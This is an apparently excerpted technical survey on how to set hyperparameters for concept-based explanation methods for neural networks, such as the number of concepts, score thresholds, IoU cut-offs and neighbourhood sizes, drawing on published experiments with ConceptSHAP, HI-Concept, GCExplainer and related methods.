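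The number of concepts with a clear meaning can rise even as their share falls. In the paper's main results, 14 of the 20 AG-News concepts (70%) had a clear meaning with m = 20. If 18 out of 30 did, the share would drop to 60%, but the user would have four more usable concepts. Someone who wants broad coverage might prefer 30 concepts and discard the 12 unclear ones.

On AG-News, Zhao and colleagues found 5 concepts best, judging by the effect of each concept on the predictions. Sun and colleagues preferred 20, looking mainly at whether people could understand the concepts and tell them apart. The two studies also used different methods and networks. There may be no single best m for a dataset.

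Sun and colleagues also ran ConceptSHAP with 20 concepts on every dataset, and many of the concepts were redundant. On a collection of real and fake news from Twitter, 80% of the concepts had a clear meaning, but only 30% were distinct. On beer reviews, only three of the 20 were distinct. ConceptSHAP might have done better with fewer concepts, since Sun and colleagues used the number that suited their own method. Still, a user can't infer from 20 readable concepts that the network uses 20 different features.

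The third set of experiments uses graph neural networks, which make predictions about points (nodes) and the links between them. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) clustered the activations of such networks with k-means. One dataset, BA-Shapes, is a graph of 700 nodes in which 80 "houses" of five nodes each are attached to a random base graph. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base.

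Magister and colleagues measured completeness as the accuracy of a decision tree trained to predict a node's label from its cluster, without correcting for chance. The tree's accuracy was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15, compared with 0.956 for the network itself. They chose 10 clusters. However, a fifth of the nodes were held out for testing, so the gap between 10 and 15 clusters amounts to about one node, and only the result for 5 clusters clearly differs from the others.

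Five clusters were too few even though there are only four classes, apparently because the network makes finer distinctions than the labels do. Each house is linked to the base graph, and the network seems to separate the house nodes nearer the link from those farther away. Magister and colleagues listed eight such kinds of house node, but with k-means on the raw activations they recovered at most five of them at any layer. An explainer can therefore miss some features even when m exceeds the number of features sought, because other clusters cover the base graph or repeat a feature.

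The same thing happened on a larger scale with BA-Community, which joins two graphs of this type and has eight classes. Thirty clusters gave an accuracy of only 0.678, although the network itself was at least 95% accurate. Magister and colleagues attribute this to the base graphs, whose many and varied nodes dominated the clusters. When some kinds of example are much more common or varied than others, rebalancing the examples may help more than raising m.

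Magister and colleagues tried 20, 30 and 40 clusters for Reddit discussion threads, which the network sorts into two types. Completeness was about 0.94 each time, and pictures of the clusters showed that using more clusters only split the same concepts.

They also measured purity, the number of changes needed to turn the surroundings of one example into those of another, so 0 means identical. On BA-Shapes, the average was 1.0 with 5 clusters, 3.4 with 10 and 2.4 with 15 when they displayed all nodes within two links, which they considered the best view. This doesn't fit their argument that a small m gives worse purity because it groups different concepts together. However, the measure uses only the three examples closest to each cluster's centre and leaves out surroundings of more than 15 nodes. A cluster that merges different concepts can look pure if its central examples happen to be of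 one kind, so examples from the edge of a cluster should be checked as well.

### Rules of thumb

In the **elbow method**, the user plots a measure against m and picks the point where the curve bends, after which more concepts bring little improvement. The evidence comes from the network itself, so the user needs no knowledge of the subject. Zhao and colleagues describe their curves as elbow-shaped, but they tested five widely spaced values of m and could locate the bend only roughly. Impact and recovering accuracy also pointed to different values of m.

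The choice of measure can also move the bend. In the landscape example, the sums of squared distances for one to four clusters are 7,617, 950, 150 and 50. On an ordinary plot, this curve bends at m = 2, where grass and foliage still share a cluster. Completeness for the same values of m is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and it bends at m = 3. For clustering methods, Magister and colleagues suggest a silhouette plot, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one. Unlike the sum of squared distances, the silhouette score can get worse when m is too large. Whatever the measure, a user needs to run several seeds at each m to tell a real bend from random variation.

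**The number of classes.** Zhao and colleagues often found that the best m rises with the number of classes, so they advise using more concepts when there are more classes. This rule is quick to apply but risks circularity. If a network has four classes and the explainer may return four concepts, the easiest way to reproduce the predictions is to make one concept per class. An article is then classified as "sports" because it scores highly on the sports concept, which hardly explains anything. Zhao and colleagues reply that their concepts are more informative than the labels, such as one that covers American sports leagues and another that covers financial news from around the world.

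In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) used 10 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, and found that each concept matched a single class. On ImageNet, they used 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, and classes shared concepts. One concept covered the faces of tigers, cheetahs and domestic cats. They attribute this difference to CIFAR-10's classes having few features in common. But they didn't vary the number of concepts within either dataset, and having exactly as many concepts as classes may have encouraged the one-to-one match on CIFAR-10. Predictions made from the concepts agreed with the network's own on 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images. Their networks learned the concepts during training, so the results may not carry over to post-hoc explainers.

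The number of classes is a reasonable starting point when searching for the number of concepts, but the best number may be lower or higher. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, enough in principle to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), a network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd has only two classes, but its explanations use ten concepts, one for each digit. Two concepts, "even" and "odd", could have reproduced the predictions, but they would not have revealed that the network recognises individual digits.

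**Overestimating and filtering.** The user asks for more concepts than seem necessary and deletes the useless ones afterwards. Zhao and colleagues delete concepts with an impact close to zero, and in their experiments the surrogate always reproduced the predictions at least as well after filtering. They recommend this partly because users who don't know the subject can't be expected to guess the right number. Their example is someone who asks for 200 concepts to explain a film-review classifier with two classes. But they warn that asking for too many concepts can damage how they are fitted, and deleting some afterwards does not repair the rest.

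This rule can also fail when two concepts are near-duplicates. Each can have an impact near zero because the other represents the same feature, but deleting both removes that feature from the explanation. It is safer to delete one concept at a time and recompute the impact of the others before deleting the next.

Comparing the vectors directly catches near-duplicates sooner. For the animal images, Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concepts whose inner product exceeded 0.95, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of less than about 18 degrees. The cut-off is also a setting, and it doesn't catch two concepts whose vectors point in different directions but which mean the same thing to a person. A report should therefore give the number of concepts requested, the number kept and the rule for removing the others.

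Filtering can correct an m that is too large, but it cannot separate features that were merged because m was too small. It therefore makes sense to err on the high side, as long as the explainer still fits well. ECO-Concept cannot adjust m during training, and Sun and colleagues write that no well-suited method for doing so exists yet.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to test how many concepts people can handle. Each participant in the concept groups saw ten photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present. The marks determined a score for each of four scene classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the participant's prediction of the network's output. Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing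 how often each reproduced the network's predictions.

| Concepts | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions | Participants who preferred this number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% | 28% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% | 33% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% | 21% |

Only 6% of participants preferred 64 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. As the list grew, participants spent more time on each image but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also overlooked more of the concepts that were present.

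Participants' predictions were poor at every list length, and not noticeably worse with longer lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen photographs for which marking every concept correctly would always give the network's answer, and so a score of 100%. A fourth group saw example images instead of concepts and was right 60.0% of the time, taking only 11.6 seconds per image. Scores varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so small differences between the groups mean little.

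The limit of 32 is a rough guide for lay users. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate. The concepts were also labelled objects and parts. Concepts from an unsupervised explainer may be harder to recognise, which would favour a shorter list.

The limit applies to how many concepts a person has to read at one time, so an explainer can extract more than it displays. Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for the animal images but showed only three for each kind of animal. The image-classification method in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) selects the concepts with enough evidence in an image, ranks them by how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to each, and displays the top three. Selection matters even more for sparse autoencoders, because no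 one could read a whole dictionary for each input.

A short list of concepts is easier to read, but it can leave out much of what drives the prediction. For the film-review classifier, the top two of ConceptSHAP's four concepts account for about 65% of the total Shapley value (0.586 out of 0.901). Both express negative sentiment, so a user who saw only those two would learn nothing about how the network detects praise.

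## Setting thresholds for when a concept counts as present

A concept can be present to any degree, but an explanation usually has to treat it as either present or absent. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept set any concept score below a cut-off, β, to zero while they fit the concepts. Methods that match single units to labelled concepts need one cut-off for how active a unit must be and another for how well its active regions must overlap the labelled ones. After fitting, the user may also filter out concepts before showing the explanation. Changing β can change the concepts themselves, while the labelling cut-offs affect only the names given to units and the filters affect only which concepts are shown.

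### The threshold on concept scores

Yeh and colleagues set β to 0.2 for their synthetic images, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for animal photographs. Setting β to 0 still removes negative scores. When they varied β from 0 to 0.3 on the synthetic images, completeness and an alignment score both stayed above 0.93. The alignment score measures how accurately the concept vectors can be used to distinguish images with a given shape from images without it. It uses its own cut-off instead of β, so the result shows that the vectors point in useful directions but doesn't show that β separates present from absent concepts. They did not repeat the test on text or photographs.

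Zhao and colleagues use β = 1/m, which gives 0.1 for their usual ten concepts. This rule would make sense if the scores were probabilities adding up to 1, because 1/m would then be an equal share. The scores are inner products of unit vectors and don't add up to 1, although Zhao and colleagues call them probabilities. They also ran ConceptSHAP at 0.3, which complicates their comparison of the two methods' impact.

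How large such a score can get by chance depends on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose an activation points in a random direction. If we rotate the space so that the concept vector lies along the first axis, the inner product is the activation's first entry. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and every entry has the same distribution, so the average square is 1/d. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the inner product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

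The distribution is close to normal, so it is easy to work out how many unrelated pairs of activation and concept would pass the threshold:

| m | β = 1/m | Standard deviations above 0 | Unrelated pairs that pass | Concepts wrongly present per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 29% | 14 |
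| 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 39% | 39 |

For BERT, a threshold of 1/m, where m is the number of concepts, is sensible with ten concepts but hardly filters anything with 100. ConceptSHAP's threshold of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so practically no unrelated pair would pass it, however many concepts there are.

If anything, the threshold β should rise slightly with the number of concepts m, because more concepts mean more chances of a false match. To keep the probability that an unrelated activation matches any concept below 5%, β would have to be about 0.09 with 10 concepts and 0.12 with 100.

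Zhao and colleagues give the default β as "0.1 = 1/n", where n is the number of concepts, so it is unclear whether they lowered β when they tried 50 and 100 concepts. Even if they did, the lower β probably didn't cause the failures they saw in those runs. A low β lets more information through to the surrogate, and Yeh and colleagues fitted 70 concepts successfully with β = 0.

A high β is more likely to disrupt fitting. A score below the threshold is set to zero and stays there when the concept vector changes slightly, so the prediction objective provides no gradient through that score to update the vector. If the vectors start in random directions, at β = 0.3 the regulariser may initially be the only source of gradient for them.

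### Checking β against real scores

Real activations don't spread evenly over all directions, so the figures in the table are only a starting point. Many image networks, for example, set negative activations to zero. If the entries are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 before this step, two unrelated activations have an average cosine of 1/π ≈ 0.32 after it. If a concept vector closely resembles one of them, as the regulariser encourages, most unrelated activations will pass a threshold of 0.3.

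Measured scores can differ greatly from the random baseline. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, ran HI-Concept with 20 concepts, and so β = 0.05, on seven language models and four datasets. On BERT, the average concept was active on 39% of texts, whereas random directions would give 8%. On GPT-J, whose layers have 4,096 dimensions, the average concept was active on 59% of texts, whereas random directions would give less than 0.1%. (These baselines assume that they scaled the vectors to length 1, as Zhao and colleagues do.) Part of the excess is legitimate, because the explainer fits its concepts to the activations and some concepts really are common. But a concept that counts as present in 59% of texts doesn't distinguish them very well.

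For ConceptSHAP, Le Bail and colleagues started at β = 0.3, aiming to keep recovering accuracy on validation data above 80%, and tried 0.2 or 0.1 if it was too low. The average concept was then active on 23% to 38% of texts, depending on the model. The two methods differ in more than β, so the threshold may not explain the lower rates.

Starting with a high β and lowering it until accuracy recovers is a reasonable procedure, but it can only detect a threshold that is too high. To detect one that is too low, the user can plot each concept's scores on held-out inputs, check what share of them exceeds β, and read some inputs that score just above it. If those inputs don't contain the concept, β is too low.

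Another option is to set the threshold at a percentile, such as the top 10% of each concept's scores. This controls how often concepts are active but assumes that they are all equally common. A quarter of AG-News articles are about sport, so a 10% limit would mark a perfect sports concept as absent from most of those sports articles.

Le Bail and colleagues also needed a cut-off after fitting, to decide which texts to compare when measuring a concept's coherence. They used Jenks natural breaks, which divides a concept's scores into two groups with as little variation as possible within each. For the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.35, the break falls between 0.05 and 0.31. The method adapts to each concept but returns two groups even when the scores have no gap, so the plot is still worth checking.

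ConceptSHAP rescales the scores above the threshold β, so if only one concept passes, it scores 1 whether its inner product was 0.31 or 0.95. To see how strongly a concept is present, a user needs the inner products from before the rescaling.

### Matching a unit to a label

Network Dissection needs two cut-offs to name a unit. Bau and colleagues first record the unit's activations at every position in every image of a labelled dataset, and find the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the regions above that value. For every labelled concept, they then compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset:

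IoU = (area both active and labelled) / (area active, labelled or both)

The unit counts as a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of that concept.

An IoU of 0.04 is a weak match. Suppose the unit is active on 5,000 pixels and lamps also cover 5,000. An overlap of 385 pixels gives 385 / (10,000 − 385) ≈ 0.04, so the unit can be called a lamp detector although 92% of its active area contains no lamp. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, since even the best examples in the original paper reach only about 0.3. It also objects that overlap can't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. Testing this would require removing the unit.

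Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular label. They also asked people whether a label described most of a unit's top 15 image patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable, so the acceptance rate for all units may be lower.

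The two cut-offs also limit the size of the concepts that can be matched to a unit. IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if one area lies entirely inside the other. These limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues leave out images that have no labels of the relevant type. A unit that responds to sky could still go unnamed because sky covers too many pixels. If the user raised the active share to 5%, the upper limit would disappear, but the lower limit would rise to 0.2% and exclude more small objects.

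### Labels at other activation levels

Both limits apply to a unit's strongest activations, but weaker activations can have different labels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", with the highest IoU. The table shows their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18. A range is "unspecialised" if its label is of a kind that the method also gives to untrained networks, mostly colours and very general concepts.

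| Activation range | Average IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

IoU was highest where the labels were least informative. Choosing the activation cut-off to maximise IoU would therefore select the lowest activation range and give labels that a random network could have produced. Running the method on an untrained network is a good way to identify labels to ignore.

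In some networks, the lowest activations are informative. In a DenseNet-161 layer that allows negative activations, values near zero fell in the middle range, and 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialised, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest. A cut-off that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations would miss whatever the strongly negative ones represent.

Some units keep a consistent meaning across activation ranges, while others don't. One unit responded to streets at every level, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across their full activation range. They cite an earlier figure of 31% for the highest activations alone. Both figures depend on subjective judgements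 of which concepts are related. Even so, a label based on the top 0.5% of activations shouldn't be used to interpret a moderate activation.

### Scores that need no threshold

A user can avoid choosing an activation cut-off by measuring how well a unit or concept ranks the inputs. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 92% that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported for concept vectors on ADE20k is a figure of this kind.

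AUROC uses the whole range of scores, and its expected value doesn't depend on how common a concept is in the dataset, so it is useful for comparing concepts of different frequency. But it can be very high even when the strongest activations have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain a dog, and that a unit activates most strongly on 400 images without dogs, then on the 100 with dogs, then on the rest. Each dog image outranks 9,500 of the 9,900 images without dogs, so the AUROC is 0.96, even though none of the unit's top 400 images contains a dog.

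Average precision exposes this problem. To compute it, we go down the ranking and, at each image with a dog, record the share of images so far that contain one. These shares average only 0.11 here. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common the concept is, so its values for dogs in Pascal and ADE20k wouldn't be directly comparable.

Both measures assume that a higher score means more of the concept, so neither suits a unit that represents a concept with moderate activations. They also don't determine whether a particular image contains the concept. Listing the concepts in an image still requires a cut-off, as does deciding which units to label.

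### Filtering the concepts

Filters can select concepts by importance, how often they occur, where they appear or how alike their examples are. For the animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues displayed a concept for a class only if the concept's average inner product with its closest image patches from that class was above 0.8. This filter gives the reader clearer examples but can hide an important concept whose examples look varied.

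*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested stricter and looser filters for which concepts to keep. Its explainer uses a language model to list visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to find them in the images. By default, it keeps concepts that occur in at least 15% of a class's images and have at least 20% overlap with the object.

The filters were tested on a ResNet-50 with five images from each ImageNet class. Better filters have a higher insertion score, meaning the network's confidence rises faster as the most important pixels are revealed, and a lower deletion score, meaning it falls faster as those pixels are removed.

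| Minimum occurrence / overlap | Concepts kept | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 5,835 | 56.81 | 11.82 |
| 15% / 20% (default) | 4,602 | Best | Best |
| 40% / 40% | 1,022 | 57.41 | 10.59 |

Elisha and colleagues don't give the default's scores on this sample, but in their main experiment it scored 59.11 and 8.49. They report 3,602 concepts for it elsewhere in the paper. They suggest that the strict filter removed useful concepts and that the loose one admitted noise. They changed both minimums together, so it's unclear which matters more. The strict filter left only about one concept per class, yet the insertion score was less than two points below the main result, so these scores may not be very sensitive to missing concepts.

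The best filter for these scores may remove concepts that reveal a network's faults. A watermark that appears in 5% of a class's images would fail the occurrence test even if it determined the prediction every time it appeared. The overlap test could remove the jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found for "basketball", because jerseys aren't part of the ball. Someone looking for shortcuts should filter by importance, measured on the inputs where the concept is present.

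A fixed importance cut-off has the same weakness as a fixed β, because its meaning changes with m. If the importances add up to 1, a cut-off of 0.05 is half the average with 10 concepts but 2.5 times the average with 50. It is often better to keep concepts in order of importance until they reach a chosen share of the total. For the film reviews, the top three of ConceptSHAP's four concepts account for 84% of the total Shapley value, so a target of 80% keeps three and a target of 90% keeps all four.

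The user should also say whether a filter only hides concepts or removes them from the surrogate. A hidden concept still contributes to the surrogate's predictions, so the reported completeness and recovering accuracy cover more concepts than the reader sees. To measure how much the displayed concepts explain by themselves, the user must set the scores of the others to zero and recompute both metrics.

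## Setting neighbourhood sizes

"Neighbourhood" means different things in different explainers. In ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, the neighbourhood size K is the number of closest examples that fitting moves a concept vector towards. In concept activation regions, the kernel width determines how far each example's influence extends. In density-based clustering, the setting is the number of nearby activations required to form a cluster. For graph networks, the neighbourhood is the piece of the input graph shown to the user, and its size doesn't affect the concepts.

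### How K shapes a concept

The ConceptSHAP regulariser rewards a high average inner product between a concept vector and the K parts in its neighbourhood. For any fixed set of K parts, this average is highest when the vector points along their mean, so the regulariser pulls each concept towards the mean of its neighbourhood.

Suppose that five image patches have activations of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0°, 2°, 30°, 40° and 50°. The first two come from nearly identical photographs of one zebra, and the other three show different zebras. If we ignore the rest of the training objective, the best concept vectors are:

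| K | Best direction | Average inner product with the K nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1° | 1.000 |
| 3 | 40° | 0.990 |
| 5 | 24° | 0.939 |

With K = 2, the near-duplicates define the concept, while with K = 5 the concept is an average that no patch closely resembles. The starting point also matters, because with K = 3 a vector that starts near 0° can get stuck at about 11°, between the duplicates and the patch at 30°.

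The average inner product can't rise with K, because each additional neighbour is no closer than the ones already included. Choosing K by the regulariser's value would therefore always favour K = 1. A fairer comparison measures every fitted concept against the same number of held-out parts, such as its ten nearest, whatever K was during fitting.

K has no effect when the weight λ₁ is 0 and should matter more when λ₁ is high, as it was when Yeh and colleagues explained animal photographs.

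### The published rules

Yeh and colleagues write that users normally choose K from domain knowledge of how often a concept should occur. They set it to half the average class size. When training in batches, they multiply the batch size by the average class's share of the data and divide by 2. Zhao and colleagues use a quarter of the batch regardless of the number of classes. For a batch of 128 and balanced classes, the rules give:

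| Classes | Average examples per class in a batch | K (Yeh and colleagues) | K (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 32 |

The rules agree for film reviews but not for the four AG-News topics, where HI-Concept's K is 32, the average number of articles per topic in a batch. The number of sports articles varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 5, so nearly half of all batches contain fewer than 32. In those batches, the regulariser pulls even a perfect sports concept towards articles on other topics. This would almost never happen with K = 16. A neighbourhood as large as a class also pulls concepts towards the class average, which may be one reason why most of HI-Concept's concepts at layer 12 corresponded to a single topic.

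Zhao and colleagues used the same K for their ConceptSHAP baseline. On AG-News, this was twice the K given by ConceptSHAP's own rule, so the baseline may have been at a disadvantage.

With 50 classes and a batch of 128, Yeh and colleagues' rule gives a K of about 1, so a single patch in each batch would determine the pull. Keeping K at 16 would require a batch of 1,600. Rare concepts have a similar problem even with few classes. A feature found in 5% of inputs appears in about six of a batch of 128, so if each input supplies one activation, at least ten of the concept's 16 neighbours will usually lack the feature.

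Both rules count whole examples, although the neighbours may be parts of examples. At BERT's layer 12, HI-Concept uses one activation per article, so K = 32 covers a quarter of the 128 activations in a batch. At an intermediate layer, 128 articles of 43 words have about 5,500 activations, and the same K would cover 0.6% of them. Zhao and colleagues report that they kept their other settings the same when they compared layers. If those settings included K = 32, the share of activations in each neighbourhood changed with the layer.

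### Evidence on K

Zhao and colleagues list the neighbourhood among HI-Concept's tunable settings, but they varied only the layer and the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues don't report trying other values of K either. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) reuses their nearest-neighbour measure to judge how coherent concepts are, but its experiments vary the weights of the training terms. Apparently, no one has published a test of K alone for this family of explainers.

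In an experiment on BERT, Zhao and colleagues removed both the regulariser and the term that pushes concepts apart, which doesn't involve K. Recovering accuracy fell from 99.90% to 95.76%, and average impact fell from 0.058 to 0.041. Sun and colleagues removed the term in ECO-Concept that makes a concept's examples consistent, and found fewer concepts with a clear meaning. These results support having a regulariser, but they don't help in choosing K.

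*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) scores input features instead of concepts, and uses K similar examples to work out what would have changed a prediction. In a sweep of K from 1 to 1,000 over 4,000 explanations, the best value was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset. If K in ConceptSHAP is as sensitive to the data, a fixed rule could easily make it several times too large or too small.

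### Kernel width in concept activation regions

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary separates activations with a concept from those without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that this assumption often fails. For example, a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart may place tigers and zebras far from each other, with no flat boundary between the striped animals and the plain ones. Their method instead represents a concept as a region, which can consist of several separate clusters.

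A kernel κ measures how close two activations are. The concept density at an activation h is:

density(h) = average κ between h and the examples with the concept − average κ between h and the examples without it

A positive density means that examples with the concept outweigh those without it around h. The common Gaussian kernel is κ = exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ is the width.

For example, suppose that activations lie on a line, with tigers at 0, zebras at 10, and lions and cows at 5. A new zebra lies at 9. With σ = 1, its density is 0.30, so the method correctly counts it as striped. With σ = 0.1, the density is practically 0, because no example is close enough to count. With σ = 100, the density is −0.001, so the method wrongly counts the zebra as plain. When σ is very large, κ is approximately 1 − distance² / 2σ², and the terms in h² cancel out of the density. The density is then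 linear in h, so the boundary is flat again.

Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples to draw the boundary. They recommend choosing the kernel by accuracy on held-out examples. On handwritten digits, the Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on held-out ones. They also propose an automatic search over the kernel type, the width and the penalty for errors. For 112 visual attributes of birds, the search did not improve on the software's default settings, so those are a reasonable place to start.

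The number of examples also affects accuracy, which levelled off on the digits at about 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. Wenkmann and Garreau extend their variance analysis to these regions for kernels whose values have an upper limit, such as the Gaussian.

Held-out accuracy measures how well the region captures the concept, and the TCAR score measures the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. Neither measures whether the network uses the concept. For the birds, the TCAR score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of examples that people had labelled as having the attribute, compared with 0.52 for the TCAV score. But TCAV is meant to measure a concept's influence on the prediction, and a feature can be present in every example without affecting the prediction.

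### Neighbour counts in density-based clustering

Density-based methods find clusters without requiring the number of clusters in advance. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) describes the two settings of DBSCAN, the best-known of these methods: a radius ε and the minimum number of points that make a region dense. Points in dense regions form the core of a cluster, points close to them form its border, and the rest are noise. The variant HDBSCAN avoids having to choose ε by trying many values and keeping the clusters that persist over a wide range of them.

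HDBSCAN still needs a minimum cluster size. It also has a setting called min_samples, and *Unsupervised Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter* (2019) notes that raising it makes the method label more points as noise.

*Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices matter. With a recommended minimum cluster size of 5, HDBSCAN left 73–95% of images unclustered in a ResNet-50 and 59–97% of samples unclustered in a network that decodes radio signals. A minimum size of 3 and a different rule for selecting clusters left fewer samples out. But tuning the settings to leave out as few radio samples as possible put nearly all of those samples into one large cluster.

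Plots of the radio network's activations showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, with no separate groups. No minimum cluster size can recover distinct concepts from activations like these, and a direction in activation space would describe them better. Users should report both the share of unclustered inputs and the size of the largest cluster, since improving one can make the other worse.

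Tuononen and colleagues also tested their clusters on radio signals unlike the training data, which should fall outside every cluster. The original method put 15.6% of these signals in a cluster, while the improved version put only two samples in one. The improved version also clustered fewer of the familiar test signals (79.0% against 91.8%). This test shows whether the clusters mark the limits of familiar data, but a single large cluster can pass it without separating any concepts.

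Magister and colleagues tried DBSCAN on the BA-Shapes graph, choosing ε from the range of the activations and the minimum number of points from the number of houses or similar structures in the graph. It recovered none of the eight kinds of house node they were looking for, because it grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes in the same position in different houses. Completeness still reached 0.920 on the raw activations and so didn't reveal the problem, because a decision tree can predict labels from many small local clusters.

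### How much of a graph to show

GCExplainer, the method of Magister and colleagues, displays a graph concept by drawing a node together with every node within n links, or hops. Changing the hop count n leaves the clusters as they are but changes their purity scores, where lower is better. For the Reddit discussion threads, the average scores were:

| Hops | 20 clusters | 30 clusters | 40 clusters |
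|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.056 | 2.056 | 2.056 |
| 2 | 9.000 | 3.115 | 4.500 |
| 3 | 6.000 | 6.000 | 6.000 |

Purity scores are best with one hop, but Magister and colleagues argue for two, because one-hop pictures showed only very simple structures and made the concepts look redundant. With two hops, it became clearer which concepts represented people reacting to a topic and which represented experts answering questions. They conclude that the scores can guide the user but are not enough for choosing the number of hops.

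Their caution is justified, because smaller pictures usually have fewer parts that can differ. At higher hop counts, most of the pictures can also exceed the score's 15-node limit and be excluded. On BA-Shapes with 15 clusters, three-hop pictures received a perfect score of 0, although Magister and colleagues found them harder to read.

The number of graph layers sets an upper limit on n. Each layer passes information one hop, so a node's activation after d layers can depend only on nodes within d hops. The Reddit network has four graph layers, so a picture of the two-hop neighbourhood may omit nodes that affected the activation.

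*Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hop count with a search for a small part of the graph that preserves the network's prediction. It studies networks that work on hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. In one dataset of co-authored papers, the search often returned only the node being explained. This showed that the network relied mainly on that node's own features, a reliance that drawing all the neighbours would have hidden.

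The search has its own setting, a penalty on the size of the explanation. As Su and colleagues relaxed this penalty on a synthetic dataset, the average explanation grew from 4 to 22 connections between nodes and links, and the divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.36 to 0.003. Unlike a fixed hop count, the penalty lets the explanation's size vary from node to node.

### How many examples to use when naming a concept

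Su and colleagues show one node per concept, and Magister and colleagues show five. Yeh and colleagues show ten image parts per concept in their user study. For film reviews, they list the most frequent words in the 500 nearest phrases.

A user who looks at only a few examples of a concept can easily miss a second meaning. If 20% of the examples have the second meaning, five examples drawn at random will all have the main one 33% of the time, and ten examples will all have it 11% of the time. It takes 14 examples to bring this risk below 5%. The nearest examples aren't drawn at random and tend to look more alike, so the user should also sample examples with lower scores.

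A long list of the phrases nearest to a concept can show when the concept's name is weak. Among the 500 phrases nearest to the first film-review concept, "worst" appeared 168 times. For the third concept, which Yeh and colleagues describe as discussion of the plot, the most frequent word was "movies", which appeared only 19 times. A list of ten well-chosen phrases could have made the two concepts look equally clear.

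Near-duplicates reduce the number of independent examples. When several of the nearest patches came from one photograph, Yeh and colleagues showed only the closest. Held-out inputs are also better for naming concepts, because the regulariser has already pulled each concept towards its nearest training examples.

### Testing K by halving and doubling it

There is little evidence for any particular K, so the user can test whether the choice matters by fitting the explainer with K/2, K and 2K, using four seeds for each. The user can then compare how much matched concepts differ between values of K with how much they differ between seeds. The batch size should stay fixed, because changing it changes the share of examples that K covers. The user should also read held-out examples of any concept that appears regularly at one value of K but not at another.

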